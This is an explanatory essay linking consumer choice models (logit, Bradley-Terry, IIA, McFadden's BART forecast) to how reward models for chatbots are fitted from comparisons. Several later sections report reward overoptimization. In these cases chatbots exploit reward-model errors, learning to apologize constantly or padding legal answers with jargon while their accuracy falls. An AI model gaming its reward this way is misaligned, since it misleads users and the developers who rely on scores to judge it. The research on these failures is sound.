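# What Consumer Choice Modeling Teaches About Learning Reward Functions from Comparisons

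## How choice models and reward models turn choices into scores

Choice modeling is the statistical study of how people pick one option from a limited set, such as the car or the bus for the trip to work. A choice model gives each option a score, which economists call its utility, and an analyst estimates the scores from choices people have made. Transport planners use these models to forecast how many people will ride a new transit line, and market researchers use them to forecast demand for new products that would be expensive to build.

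Reward modeling is newer and rests on the same idea. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so chatbot developers show people, called annotators, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which scores outputs and predicts which ones people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

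Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model is the two-option case of the multinomial logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden derived from a theory of choice in the early 1970s. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the reward model's formula "a binary logit model" and traces current chatbot training methods back to McFadden's work. Koyejo, in the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, tells students to read "utility" in choice models as "reward" in reinforcement learning. Since the 1970s, economists and market researchers have found many ways in which the logit fails to describe real people's choices, and they have developed fixes for many of them. Whether those fixes suit reward models depends on how similar the two kinds of model are and how similar their data are.

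### The random utility model

The idea behind both choice models and reward models is older than either field. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, begins the idea's history with the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who was looking for laws of human perception in 1927. Thurstone supposed that the value a stimulus has for a person fluctuates randomly. In his model, a person comparing two stimuli picks the one with the higher value at that moment, so they can answer the same question differently on different days.

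In modern notation, the utility of option i is

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

where Vᵢ is a systematic part, which depends on things the analyst can observe, and εᵢ is a random part, which the analyst does not see. The person picks the option with the highest Uᵢ. This is the random utility model. It yields probabilities of choice as soon as someone specifies how the random parts vary. Thurstone assumed normal distributions, which lead to the model that statisticians call probit.

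In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started from a rule about choice probabilities, without assuming anything about what goes on inside the person. The rule is that the odds between two options should stay the same when further options become available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it often fails when two options are near-copies of each other. Luce derived from it a formula in which each option has a positive value, and its probability is that value divided by the sum of the values of all available options. A year later the economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician H. D. Block showed that for every formula of this kind, some random utility model gives the same probabilities, though their proof did not construct the model.

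McFadden attributed the random part to the analyst's ignorance of people and options. Psychologists had treated the choice itself as a matter of chance, while McFadden assumed that each person knows exactly what he or she wants, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). McFadden later recalled in Access Magazine that he started from the idea that, in a population with varied tastes, the attributes of the options set a tipping point, and people on either side of it choose differently.

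The two readings are mathematically equivalent. One person who draws a fresh utility at every question produces the same choice probabilities as an analyst who draws people at random from a population and asks each of them once. If 70% of annotators choose answer A over answer B, they might all lean mildly towards A, or 70% might firmly prefer A while the other 30% just as firmly prefer B. A reward model's single pair of scores fits both situations equally well, and choice modelers had to develop further models, such as the mixed logit, to tell them apart.

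### From random utility to Bradley-Terry

The logit arises when the random parts are independent of one another and each follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The derivation is short. Suppose option i has drawn the random part t. A rival j loses to it if the rival's own random part falls below t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ, and this has probability exp(−exp(−(t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ))). Multiply these probabilities over all the rivals, weight the product by the density of t, and integrate over every possible t. The exponentials collect into one sum, and what remains is the multinomial logit:

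P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

The sum runs over all the options on offer, including i. Each option's probability is therefore proportional to the exponential of its systematic utility.

Lecture slides from EPFL justify the Gumbel distribution by a limit theorem. If the random part is the largest of many small unobserved influences, such as mood, experience and measurement errors, its distribution is approximately Gumbel. Ease of computation was probably the more important reason for using it. McFadden proved that, among independent and identically distributed random parts, this distribution (which he called Weibull) is the only one that leads to Luce's formula. That formula is easy to compute, whereas in 1976 a flexible model with normal errors was impractical for more than four options.

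With two options, A and B, divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(V_A):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its only input here is the difference between the two scores.

If one answer scores 2.0 and another scores 1.0, their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the model gives the first answer a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, of being chosen. Adding 5 to both scores raises the exponentials to about 1,097 and 403, but their ratio stays the same, so the probability is still 73%. A gap of 2.0 between the scores would give 88% and a gap of 3.0 would give 95%, wherever the two scores lie on the scale.

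### How developers train a reward model

The process starts with a prompt, the text that a user types. The developer's current chatbot writes two answers, or two different chatbots write one each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

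Annotators record such a preference in different ways. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces with a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle, and an early one at the AI company Anthropic with eight points and no tie. Even with these scales, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with one part replaced. A language model reads a text and turns it into a long list of numbers, from which its last layer predicts the next word. Developers remove that layer and put in its place a small one that outputs a single number, the score. Both answers go through the network, each together with the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the two scores into a probability that the annotator would choose as she did. The training loss for the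 pair, which machine learning researchers call the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

In the example with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.31 if she chose the second. Training adjusts the network's weights slightly after each batch of pairs to lower the loss. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the answer she rejected, which is 0.27 after the expected choice and 0.73 after the surprising one. Minimizing the loss over all pairs is maximum likelihood estimation, the method economists use to fit a logit. Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the data only once because a second pass tends to make the network memorize the pairs.

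Then comes the step that has no counterpart in a market survey. The developers use the reward model to tune the chatbot's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to a prompt. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the chatbot towards odd texts that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from where it started. Rawat gives the exact solution to this trade-off:

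new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / τ)

τ is the strength of the penalty. If the old policy gave our two answers equal probability and τ is 1, the new policy gives them 73% and 27% of the time, matching the annotators' choices. With τ at 0.1, the ratio becomes about 22,000 to 1. A small τ can therefore turn a modest majority among annotators into an answer the chatbot gives almost every time. This is one reason errors in the scores matter more when training a chatbot than when forecasting market shares.

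Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above so that the chatbot's own probabilities replace the scores, then fits those probabilities directly to the comparisons. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of rewards for training chatbots. An AI system can compare the answers instead, sometimes using a written list of principles; Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known version. Developers can also skip preferences and reward the chatbot when a program verifies its answer, as with math problems or code that must pass tests.

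*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, acknowledges that post-training now relies on more than human feedback but holds that human feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, and criticizes them for disclosing little about the process. According to Lambert, AI has largely replaced people in writing model answers. For comparisons, academic work finds that AI judges do about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. A small contract with a vendor for such data costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. The exact mix of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is not public.

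The mathematics is nearly the same whoever makes the comparisons. Developers can fit the same logit to an AI judge's choices, and the scores then describe the judge. Checkable rewards do not involve a choice model.

### What choices can identify

Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of such data would determine its value. Choices identify less about an option than the word "score" suggests.

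Comparisons do not identify a zero point, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. In reward modeling, the constant can even differ between prompts, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. One could add 5 to the scores of all answers about South African presidents, subtract 3 from those of all answers about goldfish, and fit the comparisons equally well. A score of 4 for an answer to one prompt and 2 for an answer to another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better. The tuning step does not depend on this information, because a constant shared by all answers to a prompt drops out of the formula for the new policy.

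Some sets of comparisons don't determine even the differences between scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that, for a fixed set of items, comparisons identify the scores, up to the constant, if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Chess players in a league can meet this condition, but chatbot answers mostly cannot, because each is a unique text that perhaps one annotator sees once. The network links these answers by giving similar scores to texts it represents in similar ways. How it ranks two answers that no one compared therefore depends on which texts it represents similarly, as well as on the annotators' choices.

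The other missing quantity is the size of the noise. Multiply all utilities by two, random parts included, and everybody still chooses the same option. The logit therefore has a hidden factor μ, large when the random part is small:

P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that if V is a sum of coefficients times attributes, the data identify only the product of μ and each coefficient. Analysts therefore set μ to 1, but Bierlaire warns that the factor still exists and matters when someone applies the model in a particular setting. Choice modelers use the term "scale" for the size of systematic utility relative to the random part.

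Two groups of annotators can value answers identically and still produce different scores. If the second group works in a hurry and the random part of its choices is twice as large, it chooses an answer 62% of the time where the first group chooses it 73% of the time, and the estimated score gap is about 0.5 instead of 1.0. The gap shrinks because the second group answers more noisily, not because it cares less about quality. Koyejo accordingly treats the missing scale as harmless within one context but asks for a normalization before anyone compares across datasets. The scale also matters in the tuning step, where halving every score has the same effect on the chatbot as doubling the penalty τ. A developer who mixes careful and hurried annotators therefore mixes two scales, which the reward model cannot separate by itself.

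### Part-worths

Market researchers usually want to know how a product's attributes contribute to its score. To find out, they use a survey method called conjoint analysis, in which respondents rate or choose among described products and the analyst infers how much they value each attribute. The utility a person attaches to one level of one attribute is called a part-worth.

Suppose a firm plans headphones that will last either 10 or 30 hours on a charge and cost either $100 or $50. Utility has no natural zero point, so the analyst can set the part-worth of one level of each attribute to zero, say 10 hours and $100. Suppose the choices then give part-worths of 1.5 for 30 hours and 1.0 for $50 (both numbers are invented). A product's utility is the sum of its part-worths, and the logit turns the utilities of the four possible products into shares.

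| Battery | Price | Utility | Share if all four are on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $100 | 0.0 | 5% |
| 10 hours | $50 | 1.0 | 13% |
| 30 hours | $100 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 30 hours | $50 | 2.5 | 60% |

The part-worths can also be used to convert features into dollars. If $50 has a part-worth of 1.0 and 20 extra hours of battery life have a part-worth of 1.5, then the extra hours are worth about $75, provided that every dollar counts the same. The problem of scale doesn't affect this figure, because noisier respondents would shrink both part-worths by the same factor and their ratio wouldn't change. This is a good reason to trust ratios of coefficients more than the coefficients themselves.

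A simple reward model has the same structure. In the linear version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers the language model uses to represent the text, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' numbers. The weights correspond to part-worths. The headphones have two attributes that a person chose and named, while GPT-2, a small early language model, has 768 such numbers and the larger LLaMA 70B has 8,192. These numbers have no labels, and in practice training changes them along with the weights, so nobody can read off how much accuracy a polite closing sentence is worth.

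### Stated and revealed choices

A stated choice is an answer to a hypothetical question, like the one about headphones. A revealed choice is one a person makes in real life, where she pays for the headphones and has to live with the battery. Economists tend to trust revealed choices more, but they only cover what is already on sale, often with attributes combined in ways that make their effects hard to separate. McFadden, whose early forecasts relied on observed trips, wrote in Access Magazine that well-structured hypothetical questions have since made forecasts for innovative products much better. Many surveys collect both kinds of choice. In an example from NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling*, each person contributes one revealed choice and three stated ones.

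An annotator's choice falls somewhere between a stated choice and a revealed one. She reads the actual answers, whereas a survey respondent usually sees only a description of the product. But she may not have asked the question, probably won't act on the answer, and gets paid whichever she picks. A user who sees two answers during a real conversation and clicks on one comes closer to making a revealed choice. Some chatbot companies collect these clicks, though they don't always use them for training.

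### Where survey data and reward data differ

A survey designer decides which attributes vary and makes them vary separately. Half of the long-lasting headphones are expensive and half are cheap, so that the effect of battery life can be separated from that of price. The qualities of free text are not varied in this way. In the South African example, the winning answer was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the annotator's one click does not show which of these qualities she rewarded. Over many thousands of pairs, a neural network can separate the qualities to some extent, but only if they vary separately often enough in the data. They do not always do so, and Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the things that reward models pick up from annotators without anyone intending it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that an annotator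 may reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

The answers available for comparison also change as the chatbot does, because developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are currently training or a closely related one. The winner of a pair only has to be better than the other answer, and both may be wrong.

Conjoint surveys and preference datasets differ most sharply in what they record about each person. A conjoint survey typically asks each respondent a dozen or more questions and records who gave which answers, so the analyst can study how people differ. The standard preference dataset that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes records only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer in each row, without identifying the annotator. Where developers do keep an identifier, it is often attached to only a few comparisons. Koyejo remarks that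 most machine learning applications pool everyone into one model, and it is hard to do otherwise with data in this form. Rawat objects that a pooled score is not a neutral "human preference". It depends on which people the company hired, how often each of them answered, and how the loss function handles their disagreements.

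## Forecasting a new railway: the multinomial logit in the San Francisco Bay Area

In 1971 Daniel McFadden wanted to test whether the multinomial logit could forecast demand for a means of transport that nobody had yet used. He had already used it to model how people in Pittsburgh travelled, but they had been choosing among familiar options. The Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) was under construction around San Francisco, and he set out to predict how many people would ride it to work. A reward model has a similar task when it scores a chatbot answer unlike any that annotators have compared. The railway forecast was easier to check, because researchers could later count the passengers.

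### McFadden's forecast

Transport planners in 1970 mostly relied on gravity models. They divided a city into zones, counted the trips between them, and assumed that the number of trips between two zones grows with their size and shrinks with the travel time, much as gravity weakens with distance. Adding people up by zone threw away details such as whether a traveler had a car available. Gravity models were also little help in predicting what would happen if the city moved a bus line or built a railway.

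McFadden proposed to model each traveler's choice instead, using details such as the number of blocks to the bus stop and the minutes spent waiting. His team's motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel." They ran a survey in 1972 and a larger one in 1973, and in 1975, with BART running, they interviewed the same people again.

McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, reports the result that made the project famous. The team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and in 1975 it carried 6.2%. The official forecast, based loosely on gravity models with what McFadden calls "a dollop of BART boosterism", had been about 15%. This comparison has since become a standard story about the power of choice models. David Henderson, for instance, repeats the three numbers without qualification in a short biography of McFadden on the website Econlib.

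"To some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons," McFadden writes. The team overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. It also overestimated how many people would keep using buses after BART opened.

### The model behind a forecast

Kenneth Train, then at Berkeley, had published a much more detailed check 25 years earlier. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) compared the predictions of a logit model estimated before BART service was available with what workers did afterwards. The estimation sample had 771 workers, of whom 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one.

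The model has 22 coefficients, for variables such as cost, time, income and cars. The coefficient for walking is −0.0689 per minute of the round trip, so ten more minutes of walking cut the odds of taking the bus rather than driving by about half. Train measured cost relative to wages, so dividing a time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the value of that time in hours' pay. Workers behaved as if they would give up 2.43 hours' pay to avoid an hour of walking, 2.27 to avoid an hour of driving and 0.91 to avoid an hour on a bus.

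That last pair looks odd, since people supposedly dislike buses. Train's explanation is that driving in rush hour is tiring, and that much of what people dislike about public transport, such as discomfort or the risk of crime, does not grow with time on board. The model puts such things into a constant for each way of travelling, which captures the average effect of everything the analyst did not measure.

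To forecast BART use, Train had to add three options to the model that no one in the sample had ever had: walking to a station, taking a bus to it, and driving to it. Their times and costs were easy to calculate, but their constants could not be estimated because nobody had yet chosen BART. Train therefore gave driving to BART the constant for driving to a bus, and gave the other two options the constant for walking to a bus, which the model sets to zero as its reference point. Adding the new options to the logit formula beside the old ones relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

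### Where the error was

Train compared the predictions with the choices of workers surveyed after BART had opened:

| Way to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.19% | 59.53% |
| Carpool | 20.95% | 21.57% |
| Bus, on foot to the stop | 11.37% | 10.71% |
| Bus, by car to the stop | 2.20% | 1.42% |
| BART, on foot to the station | 7.53% | 0.63% |
| BART, by bus to the station | 0.82% | 0.94% |
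| BART, by car to the station | 3.94% | 5.20% |

The three BART rows add up to a predicted share of 12.3%, but the actual share was 6.8%. The prediction was closer to the official forecast of 15% than to the actual share. For all public transport, including buses, the model predicted 25.9% and the actual share was 18.9%, so the prediction was 37% too high.

Almost all of the model's 7.0-point overestimate for public transport comes from one row, walking to BART, which it overestimated by 6.9 percentage points. Its other errors on buses and trains are small and nearly cancel out. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 635 workers, in which the model predicted that about 48 people would walk to BART and four did.

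Nothing in the pre-BART data indicated the result in this row. The model correctly predicted 68% of the choices in its own sample, and most of its coefficients were statistically significant and had sensible signs.

### Train's three diagnoses

IIA was an obvious possible cause of the forecasting error. A logit treats the five ways of using public transport as if they were no more alike than a bus and a car, which tends to inflate their combined predicted share when a new one is added. Train tested this explanation with two models without IIA. In both, a worker first chooses among driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then, if he chose public transport, picks a particular kind. To rate public transport in the first step, one model uses the attributes of the kind the worker is most likely to pick, and the other combines the attributes of all the kinds available to him.

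The first of these models still overpredicted public transport by 35%, and the second by 22%. Train concluded that IIA was not the main cause, though it might have contributed. It may have contributed somewhat more than his wording suggests, since the second model removed about two fifths of the original excess. But that model does not have IIA, so something else must explain the remaining 22%.

Train next asked whether people value the same attribute differently on BART than on the bus, which the pre-BART data could not show. Riders might find a minute on board more pleasant, a minute's wait indoors might bother them less, and a walk through the big parking lots around many BART stations might be worse than a walk along a street. He tested ride time, transfer waits, the time between services and walking time on the post-BART data, and found no significant difference in how people valued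 any of them on BART and on the bus.

The other possibility was that BART had attributes that no earlier way of travelling had, so the model could not include them. Their effect would show up in the constant. Train re-estimated the model on the post-BART sample with a separate constant for walking to BART, and that constant was significantly below zero. Something about this option put people off beyond its measured time and cost, but the constant doesn't identify what it was. By a rough calculation that treats all workers as alike, lowering the predicted share to the actual one would have required a constant of about −2.5, equivalent to adding 37 minutes of walking to every round trip.

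McFadden's later summary differs slightly from this, attributing the mistake to people's willingness to walk to public transport in general. Train found no sign that workers minded a minute's walk to BART more than a minute's walk to a bus, and attributed the problem to other factors that came with walking to BART. Only four people in the sample walked to BART, so neither account can be very precise.

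Train's last diagnosis concerned the travel-time data, which came from computer simulations of the transit system. For 1972, the project's staff had updated a simulation of the real 1965 system. For 1975, they had worked backwards from a simulation of the system planned for 1980, which included many new bus lines. They removed the lines that did not exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining ones. The average walk to the bus was 1.78 times as long in the pre-BART data as in the post-BART data, although the bus system had hardly changed. Understating the walks makes buses look too attractive, which fits the model's smaller errors on buses. The walks to BART stations were about right, so this mistake cannot explain the big error.

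Train called his conclusions tentative. His colleagues were preparing new travel data by hand, and he planned to repeat the tests on them.

### Where the famous 6.3% appears

If walking to BART was the problem, the rest of the model might still be sound. To find out, Train removed that option from everyone's choices, removed the four people who had taken it, and ran the forecast again. Adding up his rows by type of transport gives the following shares:

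| Way to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

McFadden's article charts the project's predicted and actual shares, and all eight numbers match these. The chart labels them as a pre-BART model's forecast and post-BART choices, and the article does not mention leaving anyone out. The famous 6.3% is therefore very likely a forecast for BART that excludes the people who walk to it.

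The forecast is still an achievement, because the model was estimated without any data on rail trips and came close on how many people would reach BART by car or bus. But Train had a reason to drop the option of walking to BART only because he already had data from after BART opened. A planner in 1973 would have had no grounds for dropping it, and with it included the model predicted 12.3%.

The closeness of 6.3% and 6.2% is also partly luck. The actual figure is based on 39 passengers among 631 workers. If these were a random sample, chance alone could easily have moved it a percentage point in either direction.

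### An attribute that is not in the data

Train's difficulty with the constants applies to any model that learns weights from choices. If an attribute never varies in the data, any weight on it fits the data equally well. A headphone survey in which no product has noise cancellation cannot produce a part-worth for noise cancellation, however many people take part.

The same holds for a reward model, though it is harder to notice. Suppose annotators never compared an answer containing an invented court case, and the chatbot later starts inventing them. The comparisons give no direct evidence of how much people would mind. The network still scores the new answer much like the familiar texts it resembles, which may well be carefully sourced legal answers. Train had to choose his constants by hand and could write down the assumption behind each one, but a neural network's assumptions are spread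 over millions or billions of weights, and two networks that fit the comparisons equally well can differ in their assumptions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting loss the reward-model generalization gap. It defines this gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the kind of answers it was trained on and how well it predicts them on the answers the tuned chatbot gives.

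*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment that measured how much accuracy a reward model loses on unfamiliar text. The model chose the preferred answer 72.3% of the time on familiar prompts and answers. Its accuracy fell to 65.7% when the experimenters replaced some words in the answers with random ones. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered accuracy by only two points. Guessing would score 50%, so the random words removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance.

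Random words only crudely imitate training, which changes the chatbot's answers in a particular direction. The same survey cites a more realistic test of direct preference optimization, the method that skips the separate reward model. The method's scores lost up to 7% in accuracy on answers written by a different chatbot, a larger drop than ordinary reward models had.

Average accuracy can also hide the kind of error Train found. His model did tolerably well on six of the seven ways of getting to work but was wrong by a factor of twelve on the other. Similarly, a reward model that badly overrates one rare type of answer would lose very little average accuracy, because that type hardly appears in the test.

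### Training that looks for the errors

Commuters chose whether to use BART with the stations and parking lots it had, and they had no reason to exploit errors in McFadden's model. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when that score is mistaken. A closer comparison would be a planner who used the 1973 model to pick the best of ten thousand imaginary railways. He would probably pick one that the model badly overrated, since overrated railways would be concentrated at the top of the list.

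*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. This would do little harm among ordinary answers, because most of them do not apologize. But training a chatbot against such a model rewards it for apologizing all the time.

Researchers call the general problem overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage of training at which a higher score from the reward model goes with a lower true reward. Measuring true reward would require new human judgments at every step, so in 2023 Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They tracked the gold score as the chatbot moved away from its starting point, measuring the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the probabilities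 the chatbot gives to its answers change. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of this distance, then fell. Because the annotators were simulated, the study is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the point at which real people's ratings would start to fall.

A legal chatbot in *Better Call Reward* (2026) went wrong much sooner. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, its average training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger test of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only four. Its answers had also grown by 86 words on average, with more citations and legal jargon. This is evidence about training on an imperfect reward in general, but it does not show how often reward models fitted to human comparisons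 fail so badly.

Developers run into this problem in practice. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's own data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The developers therefore tuned the chatbot only on prompts taken from that data. They also left out math prompts at this stage, because including them had lowered the score on a math competition benchmark by 2%. For math, they instead used rewards that a program can check. This resembles Train's decision to drop walking to BART and trust the model on the rest. It is only a partial remedy, because the chatbot can still give a new kind of answer to a familiar prompt. The paper reports that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar answers better.

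A reward can stay accurate as the chatbot changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model using an AI judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers had first calibrated the judge by adjusting its probabilities to match how often answers are correct. They then checked all 25,600 answers from a training run against an answer key. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 4 and 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, so the judge was slightly too strict throughout and the chatbot did not learn to fool it. Answers grew longer without receiving higher rewards. This is encouraging, but the run was short and the questions had known right answers. The judge was also not a Bradley-Terry model of anyone's preferences, so the result is little evidence about qualities like tone or tact, which have no answer key.

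Train could correct his constant for walking to BART once people had the option and most had not taken it. The equivalent for a reward model is to collect new comparisons of the chatbot's current answers. These cost money and take time, so researchers are looking for ways to update the reward model without them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry reward models trained on fixed data become unreliable once the chatbot's answers drift away from that data. Its method uses the reward model to sort the chatbot's latest answers into good and bad, discards the doubtful cases, and trains the reward model further on the rest. This may make the scores more consistent on new kinds of text. But the labels come from the reward model's own judgments, so if it has never had evidence that people dislike invented court cases, sorting more answers will not by itself provide that evidence.

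## Red buses, blue buses and near-duplicate chatbot answers

When Kenneth Train added BART to his model of Bay Area commuters, he assumed the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and his tests suggested that this assumption was not the main cause of his error. IIA does more harm when some options are near-copies of each other. Chatbot answers are often near-copies because developers tend to sample several from the same chatbot for the same prompt.

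### What IIA requires

Write P(i | C) for the probability that a person chooses option i from the set C. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, define IIA as the requirement that, for any two sets C₁ and C₂ that both contain i and j,

P(i | C₁) / P(j | C₁) = P(i | C₂) / P(j | C₂)

The multinomial logit always meets this requirement. The two probabilities in each ratio have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), an expression that includes no third option.

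This is convenient because an analyst who knows the choice probabilities for a full set of options can work them out for any smaller set without going back to the utilities, as Betancourt (2026) shows in *Discrete Choice Modeling*. If the most popular of the four headphones in the earlier example sold out, the logit would multiply the shares of the other three by about 2.5. Adding an option is almost as easy, since the analyst only needs its odds against the existing ones.

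*Debreu's choice model* credits the economist Gerard Debreu with raising the best-known objection to Luce's model in 1960. Students now learn it as a story about buses. In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire supposes that the car and the bus take equally long and that travel time is the only attribute in the model. The two options then have the same systematic utility, and the logit gives each a probability of 1/2. Now the bus company paints half its buses red and half blue. If the analyst lists red and blue buses separately, all three options have the same systematic utility, and the logit gives each a probability of 1/3. The predicted share of public transport rises from 50% to 67%, although only the color of the buses has changed. With buses in ten colors, the car's share would fall to 9%.

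This is unlikely, because drivers have no reason to switch to a bus because of its color. The car should keep its 50% share, and the red and blue buses should get 25% each. The odds of choosing the car over the blue bus would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1 when the red bus is added, which IIA rules out.

The mistake comes from the logit's assumption that the random parts of the utilities are independent. Bierlaire's model leaves out fare, comfort, convenience and the time between buses, so they belong to the random part, and a red bus shares all of them with a blue one. Someone who dislikes the blue bus for its hard seats will dislike the red one too, but the logit gives them the same chance of liking the red one as any other commuter.

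IIA is sometimes reasonable. Betancourt points out that additional red buses might shorten waits or free up seats, and some drivers might well switch to the bus. Whether the logit's forecast is sensible depends on whether the new option offers people anything the old ones did not. IIA can also fail because an added option makes one of the others look better, as decoys do, but it fails in the bus example without any such psychological effect.

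### Nested logit and correlated probit

Ben-Akiva proposed a repair in 1973, the nested logit. The analyst sorts similar options into groups called nests, and the probability of an option is the probability of its nest times the probability of the option within the nest:

P(red bus) = P(bus) × P(red bus | bus)

Both factors are logits. Within the bus nest, red and blue are equally good, so each gets 1/2. For the choice between car and bus, the model needs a single utility for the whole nest, and it uses the expected utility of the best bus in it. With two buses of systematic utility V, this is V + λ ln 2, up to a constant. The car, also with utility V, then has the probability

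P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the utilities of the two buses is 1 − λ². If λ is 1, the utilities are uncorrelated, so a commuter gains from having two buses because he can take whichever suits him better. The car's share is then 1/3, as in the plain logit. As λ approaches 0, the buses become copies, a second one adds nothing, and the car's share rises to 1/2. When λ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.75 and the car's share is 41%.

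Analysts estimate λ from choices. Bierlaire uses 2,544 choices among three airline itineraries: a nonstop flight, a one-stop flight on a single airline, and a one-stop flight with a change of airline. He puts the two one-stop itineraries in a nest and estimates λ at 0.546, which implies a correlation of about 0.70 between their utilities. A statistical test clearly rejects the plain logit.

*Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* notes that the nested logit still has IIA inside each nest, though not between options in different nests. The analyst must also decide which options belong together. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire knew of no technique for finding the best grouping directly from the data, and the number of possible groupings quickly becomes very large. A variant called the cross-nested logit at least lets an option belong to several nests to different degrees.

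The correlated probit uses no nests and instead assumes that the random parts follow a joint normal distribution, in which each pair of options can have its own correlation. Suppose that the car and the two buses have the same average utility and the same variance, and that the car's utility is independent of the buses'. The car's share is then 33% if the two buses are uncorrelated, 45% if their correlation is 0.9, and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire call the ability to capture all correlations the probit's main advantage, but say its complexity had kept applications rare. Bhat, Eluru and Copperman, in *Flexible Model Structures for Discrete Choice Analysis*, describe another solution, in which the coefficients of a logit vary from person to person.

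### One short answer against three long ones

IIA can often fail for chatbot answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a chatbot that guesses a person's favorite pet. If half of all people prefer dogs, offering "feline" in addition to "dog" and "cat" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog". But the logit model lowers the predicted share for "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3.

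To see what this does to a reward model, they ran an experiment with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They sampled 200 answers each from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, half for training and half for testing. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short "no", while GPT-4 tended to add a few facts, such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project. They used the training answers to build two sets of 800 queries each. Every query in the first set offered one answer from each model, while every query in the second offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

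The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. For each query, they asked it to pick its favorite answer, telling it 30% of the time that it wanted something concise and 70% of the time that it wanted to learn more about the question. In both training sets, it chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. The reward model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, trained with the usual logit loss. The researchers tested it on 1,000 pairs with one answer of each kind.

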